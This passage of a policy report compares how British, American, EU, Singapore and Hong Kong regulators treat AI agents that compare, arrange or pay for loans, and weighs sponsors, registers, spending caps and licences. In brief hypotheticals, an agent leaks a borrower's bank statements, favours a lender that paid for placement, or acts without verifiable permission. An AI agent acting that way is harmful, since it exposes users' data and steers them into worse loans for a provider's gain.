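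The line is harder to draw for investments, where a recommendation based on someone's own circumstances requires a licence. Mills points out that general-purpose chatbots can tailor answers to one person, while firms licensed only for the new "targeted support" must make suggestions for groups of similar customers. About 26% of British adults trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, but few realise that the formal routes to compensation will not apply.

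### Two chatbots that help Ana borrow

Suppose one chatbot only compares loans for Ana's roof, while another also applies for them. The table separates the comparison chatbot into two versions and adds a more powerful version of the one that applies:

| What the chatbot does | United Kingdom | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists published rates, with no links and no commission | Probably no licence | No licence | Probably no licence |
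| Compares loans and sends Ana to a lender for a commission | Credit broking | Depends on whether it presents the loan or merely introduces her | Depends on the state |
| Fills in and submits her application | Credit broking | Credit intermediary, if anyone pays the provider | Depends on the state |
| Also receives the loan and pays the roofer | Credit broking and probably payment services | Credit intermediary and probably payment services | Probably money transmission, plus any state broking licence |

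The two comparison chatbots might give Ana the same answer, but a link and a commission can bring one of them inside the regulatory perimeter. A provider could therefore launch without a licence and need one later. Mills lists referral fees, paid placement and preferential routing among the changes that could cause this. Regulating commissions makes sense, but a chatbot that earns no commission and has millions of users can also steer many people into a bad loan through a simple error.

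General-purpose agents are the hardest case. Ana could ask an agent that fills in any web form to complete a loan application, even though its provider might never have intended to enter the credit business. A British regulator would have to decide whether the provider was broking credit by way of business or had only supplied a tool. A cautious provider could stop the agent before it submits the form and let Ana submit it, but this may not be enough, because helping to prepare an application can also count as broking.

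### What British regulators have proposed

British regulators have published more on this subject than most. In March 2026, the FCA said it would consider whether agent payments needed new or amended rules, which Payment Expert (2026) called the regulator's most concrete commitment so far. The review is part of joint work with the Treasury to modernise payment regulation, according to a summary by the law firm Linklaters, *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins*.

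#### The Mills Review

The Mills Review followed in July with recommendations to the FCA's board and executives, who decide whether to adopt them. Mills concludes that the existing framework is sound and should adapt gradually. The framework works well while AI supports human decisions, but less well once humans only approve or observe what an agent does.

The first recommendation is that the FCA review general-purpose AI outside the regulatory perimeter within three to six months, that is, between October 2026 and January 2027. The review would cover savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt. Afterwards, the FCA could change its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter or change nothing. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, another law firm's summary, states that the FCA "will" carry out the review, which is firmer than the recommendation.

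Mills also points to the Designated Activities Regime, under which the Treasury can bring one activity within the FCA's rules without requiring a full licence. This would suit general-purpose agents well. For example, the FCA could require any agent that submits a loan application to identify itself and leave the final acceptance to the borrower, without requiring the agent's provider to be licensed as a broker.

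Another recommendation is a framework for agents that act in financial services. It would set minimum conditions for valid instructions, for mandates with limits that the customer can cancel, and for linking each agent to a person's identity. Mills offers four ways to build it:

| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A protocol that firms must follow when they build agents | Directly addresses agents | Would need to work with other countries' systems |
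| Standards within Open Finance, a planned extension of open banking to savings, loans and other products | Covers more than payments and builds on work already under way | May arrive after agents are in wide use |
| Principles agreed with international standard-setters | Could work across borders | Principles would still need detailed national rules |
| A protocol for the whole economy, built with other regulators | One system for banking, energy and other services | May exceed the FCA's powers or capacity |

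The review recommends Open Finance, possibly combined with the protocol. The main drawback of Open Finance is the delay, which is serious for borrowing because agents can already fill in lenders' web forms. The FCA could publish a short standard for loan mandates first and add it to Open Finance later.

#### The autumn statements

On 16 October, the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, gave the speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. According to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026), the FCA plans a framework that covers agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. These four areas closely match the Mills recommendation.

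The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the FCA and the British regulators for competition, data protection and communications. Its March paper on agents made clear that no UK regulator will accept "my agent did it" as a defence, according to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*. On 30 October, the four regulators published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. They wrote to ministers on 16 November with their expectations of firms that launch such products, as DRCF (2026) announced.

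Cooperation between regulators matters because one failure can involve several of them. If an agent leaks Ana's bank statements and then recommends a lender that paid for the top position, the data, competition and financial regulators could all have a case.

#### The expectations of November 2026

The FCA published its expectations for agents in late November. These expectations apply to financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Albu, the FCA's main concern is agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions quickly and on a large scale.

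Providers must assess what their agents do, and calling themselves technology companies does not exempt them. Activities that may need authorisation include payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice. The FCA expects clear disclaimers about the limits of AI-generated financial information, supported by safeguards in the product. It has said it will use its powers against unlicensed services if necessary. Some products may need a licence at launch and others only as they develop, so a provider should repeat the assessment whenever it adds a feature or source of income.

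Financial firms and their senior managers remain responsible for the AI they use, even if another company supplied it. As firms prepare to deal with customers' agents, they should also plan how customers can get help if something goes wrong.

The FCA asks firms to consider whether to accept payments from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on if they did. It neither approves nor forbids such payments, so firms can experiment, but many may refuse. Mills predicts that a firm that cannot tell who would bear a loss will ask the customer to confirm every step. American banks' recent terms on outside agents suggest that this prediction is realistic.

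The expectations describe duties that already bind firms and do not create new licensing requirements. One is the Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to avoid foreseeable harm to retail customers. A firm that ignores the expectations risks breaching those duties. On 30 November, the FCA added examples of good and poor practice, as O'Hanlon reported.

### The United States

American authorities are still mostly asking questions about agents. At a House Financial Services Committee hearing on 2 September 2026, Heath Tarbert of Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, argued that agents need programmable payment systems that run around the clock. Lawmakers asked what identity controls are needed when software starts a payment, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026). Circle earns more when people hold and use USDC, so its testimony is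 more useful on how such payments work than on whether they need tighter rules.

In a speech on 16 November, Barr warned about faster bank runs and discussed agents that try to act inside retail customers' accounts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026), he relied on reports from major banks, which cannot always verify an agent's permission, and gave no count of affected accounts. The headline of Charles (2026), *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*, goes further than this evidence, because a bank that cannot verify an agent's permission does not know that the agent lacks it.

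PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reports that financial officials on opposite sides of the world raised two concerns on the same day. Financial institutions must stay accountable for their own agents, and they need a way to tell whether a customer's agent has authority to act. One of the officials was very probably Barr, but the other's identity is less clear. Agreement on these problems is still far from agreement on rules, and the officials' speeches are not binding.

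FinCEN's rules are binding, but they cover money transmission and anti-money-laundering, not the quality of an agent's decisions. An American provider that never holds money and arranges only personal loans may therefore need no federal licence, while a British one would probably need FCA authorisation.

### The EU, Singapore and Hong Kong

EU law already covers many agent providers through its licences for payment initiation and its rules on credit intermediaries. Providers must also identify themselves to the bank for each payment. This gives banks some of the information they need, but not which agent acted or what the customer allowed.

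Mills notes that the EU is also addressing agents' authority through the AI Act and PSD3, a reform of its payment law. The AI Act is less relevant to borrowers' agents than this suggests, because its high-risk rules for AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness apply to the lender's scoring system rather than the agent that fills in Ana's application.

Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It asks organisations to limit what agents can do, give them traceable identities and keep humans accountable for them. It covers all industries, so it does not replace the licences that payment companies and moneylenders need. Industry trials convened by Singapore's central bank may influence payments more than the framework does, because the card networks taking part can build the results into their own rules.

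Hong Kong's banking regulator told banks in 2024 that their boards and senior managers remain accountable for decisions made with generative AI. It also wanted humans involved during the early use of customer-facing systems. This guidance covers banks' own AI, while the know-your-agent trials of 2026 deal with agents that make payments.

An older Hong Kong rule may be more useful for borrowing. It requires licensed moneylenders to ask applicants whether a third party helped arrange the loan. The rule targets dishonest loan intermediaries, but other countries could have lenders ask the same question about AI agents. This would give the lender a provider to check without requiring a new licence.

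The table compares the main texts:

| Text | Who is bound | Binding? | Identity | Liability | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Mills, July 2026 | Nobody; it advises the FCA | No | Link each agent to a consumer and a mandate | Clarify how existing duties apply | Review AI's role in mortgages and debt management |
| UK: FCA framework plan, October 2026 | Nobody yet | No | Agent identity is part of the plan | Accountability is part of the plan | Mills's definition of agentic finance includes lending |
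| UK: FCA expectations, November 2026 | Financial firms, and providers that carry out regulated activities | Through existing rules | Work out how to recognise agents and what they may do | Firms stay responsible for their AI | Arranging loans may need a licence |
| US: money transmission rules | Businesses that move others' money | Yes | Identify some customers and keep records | No general rule on agents' mistakes | Not a lending licence |
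| US: Barr's speech, November 2026 | Nobody | No | Verify consent for specific actions | No allocation of losses | No lending rule |
| EU: payment and consumer credit directives | Payment providers, lenders and paid credit intermediaries | Yes, through national law | The provider identifies itself to the bank | Refund duties for unauthorised payments | Oversight of intermediaries |
| Singapore: agent framework, January 2026 | Nobody; organisations can adopt it | No | Traceable agent identities | Humans stay accountable | No lending licence |
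| Hong Kong: AI guidance for banks, 2024 | Banks | Supervisory guidance | Not a scheme for customers' agents | Boards and senior managers stay accountable | Applies to banks' AI, whatever the product |

None of these texts settles who pays when an authorised agent makes a bad decision within its limits.

### Is existing law enough?

One argument for keeping existing law is that it already covers companies that use AI agents. In Britain, a company that brokers loans needs a licence whether it uses a call centre or an agent, and it cannot transfer its legal duties to an AI system. Another argument is that new rules could quickly become outdated. The FCA, the financial regulator, argues in its speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that legislation "will never keep up" with technology.

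UK Finance (2025), the trade body for British banks, opposes introducing new regulation "prematurely" and wants any intervention to target specific points of real uncertainty. Its members would pay much of the cost of new rules, but their position has some independent support. Respondents to the Mills Review mostly asked for clearer explanations of the current system, and no firm asked to change the rules that hold senior managers accountable.

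Breeden, of the Bank of England, said that regulatory frameworks were "not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a human check every action was unlikely to be realistic, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. She also warned that competing protocols could shut out some agents and shops.

The existing-law view is most convincing on responsibility, since few of the failures covered so far happened because the law let a company blame its software. The view is weaker on verification. A bank may have a duty to check an agent's authority, but that duty alone doesn't give it a reliable way to do so. Mills observes that Britain has no definition of agent identity and no register of the companies that operate agents. Existing law also has little effect on loans where the agreement names no debtor and no regulated firm takes part.

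### Four policy options

Regulators could fill these gaps in several ways, and each would fix a different failure:

| Option | Failure it would fix | Failure it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named human sponsor | Nobody to question or sue | A sponsor with no money or real control | Discourages people from sponsoring useful agents |
| A public register | Impostors, and providers that nobody can contact | A registered agent that makes bad decisions | Loss of privacy, and power for whoever runs it |
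| Caps by risk tier | Large losses from one agent | Small losses across many agents | Blocks some legitimate large transactions |
| Licences for providers | Dishonest advice, weak controls and unpaid compensation | Software without a provider, and some foreign providers | Fewer small competitors |

#### A named human sponsor

An agent that uses its principal's bank account already has an identified person or company behind it, so requiring a sponsor would add little. The requirement would help most with self-custodied wallets and with agent loans that name no borrower.

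Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have a responsible human with real control. A sponsor would need the same control, and enough money to pay for at least part of the harm. Unlimited liability would discourage paid stand-ins, but it would also deter a careful owner who wants her agent to buy data. A better rule would make sponsors liable up to the agent's spending and borrowing limit, and beyond it if they were careless or dishonest.

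#### A public register

Registering the companies that operate agents, along with the public keys their agents use, would be more practical than registering every agent. Software can make thousands of copies of itself, so a register of every agent would be out of date immediately.

Britain's open banking directory helps banks confirm that a program asking for access belongs to an authorised company. The FCA could add agents' keys to a similar directory and remove them when a provider loses its licence. This would cost much less than building a new system and would not require making customers' names public. The directory would cover only licensed providers, so a bank would still need its own policy for unlicensed ones.

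A directory entry shouldn't look like a safety certificate, because it would show who runs the agent without showing whether the agent chooses loans well.

#### Caps by risk tier

Tiered rules would let an agent do more as the checks on it become stronger. EU law has long allowed lighter identity checks for some prepaid products holding no more than €150. A similar scheme for agents might look like this, with invented limits:

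| Checks completed | Daily payments | Borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | None |
| Principal identified | $1,000 | Only after the principal confirms each loan |
| Principal and provider identified, mandate signed | The limit in the mandate | Up to the mandate's total debt cap |

Software can enforce spending caps easily because it doesn't have to judge whether a purchase is sensible. However, someone with 40 anonymous agents could spend $2,000 a day in the lowest tier. In the other tiers, the cap should apply to the combined spending of all a principal's agents, which would require firms to share running totals.

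No regulated firm enforces a cap on payments between self-custodied wallets. Exchanges could limit how much they send to an unidentified agent's wallet, but not what the agent later earns from other wallets.

#### Licences for providers

A licence is the only one of the four options that gives a regulator direct power over how an agent works. The regulator could require the provider to test its agent, disclose commissions, keep records and hold insurance for customers' claims. These duties address harms that a register or a spending cap would miss, such as an agent that always recommends the lender paying the highest commission.

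Licensing costs weigh more heavily on small providers. A developer with 500 customers who each pay €5 a month would have an annual income of €30,000, less than the €50,000 of capital required for payment initiation. For a provider with a million customers, the same capital amounts to five cents per customer. Requiring a licence for every agent that can spend money would therefore favour large technology companies, including those that already control the devices and apps people use.

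Requiring a licence only for providers that start payments from bank accounts, hold customers' money or arrange credit would limit this problem. British law also offers small firms a cheaper option for some activities, including credit broking. A business can act as the "appointed representative" of an authorised firm, which accepts responsibility for what the representative does. A small provider could build the agent while a licensed broker takes responsibility for the loans the agent arranges. The broker would need the power to inspect the software and switch off its lending features, since it would otherwise be responsible for something it could not control.
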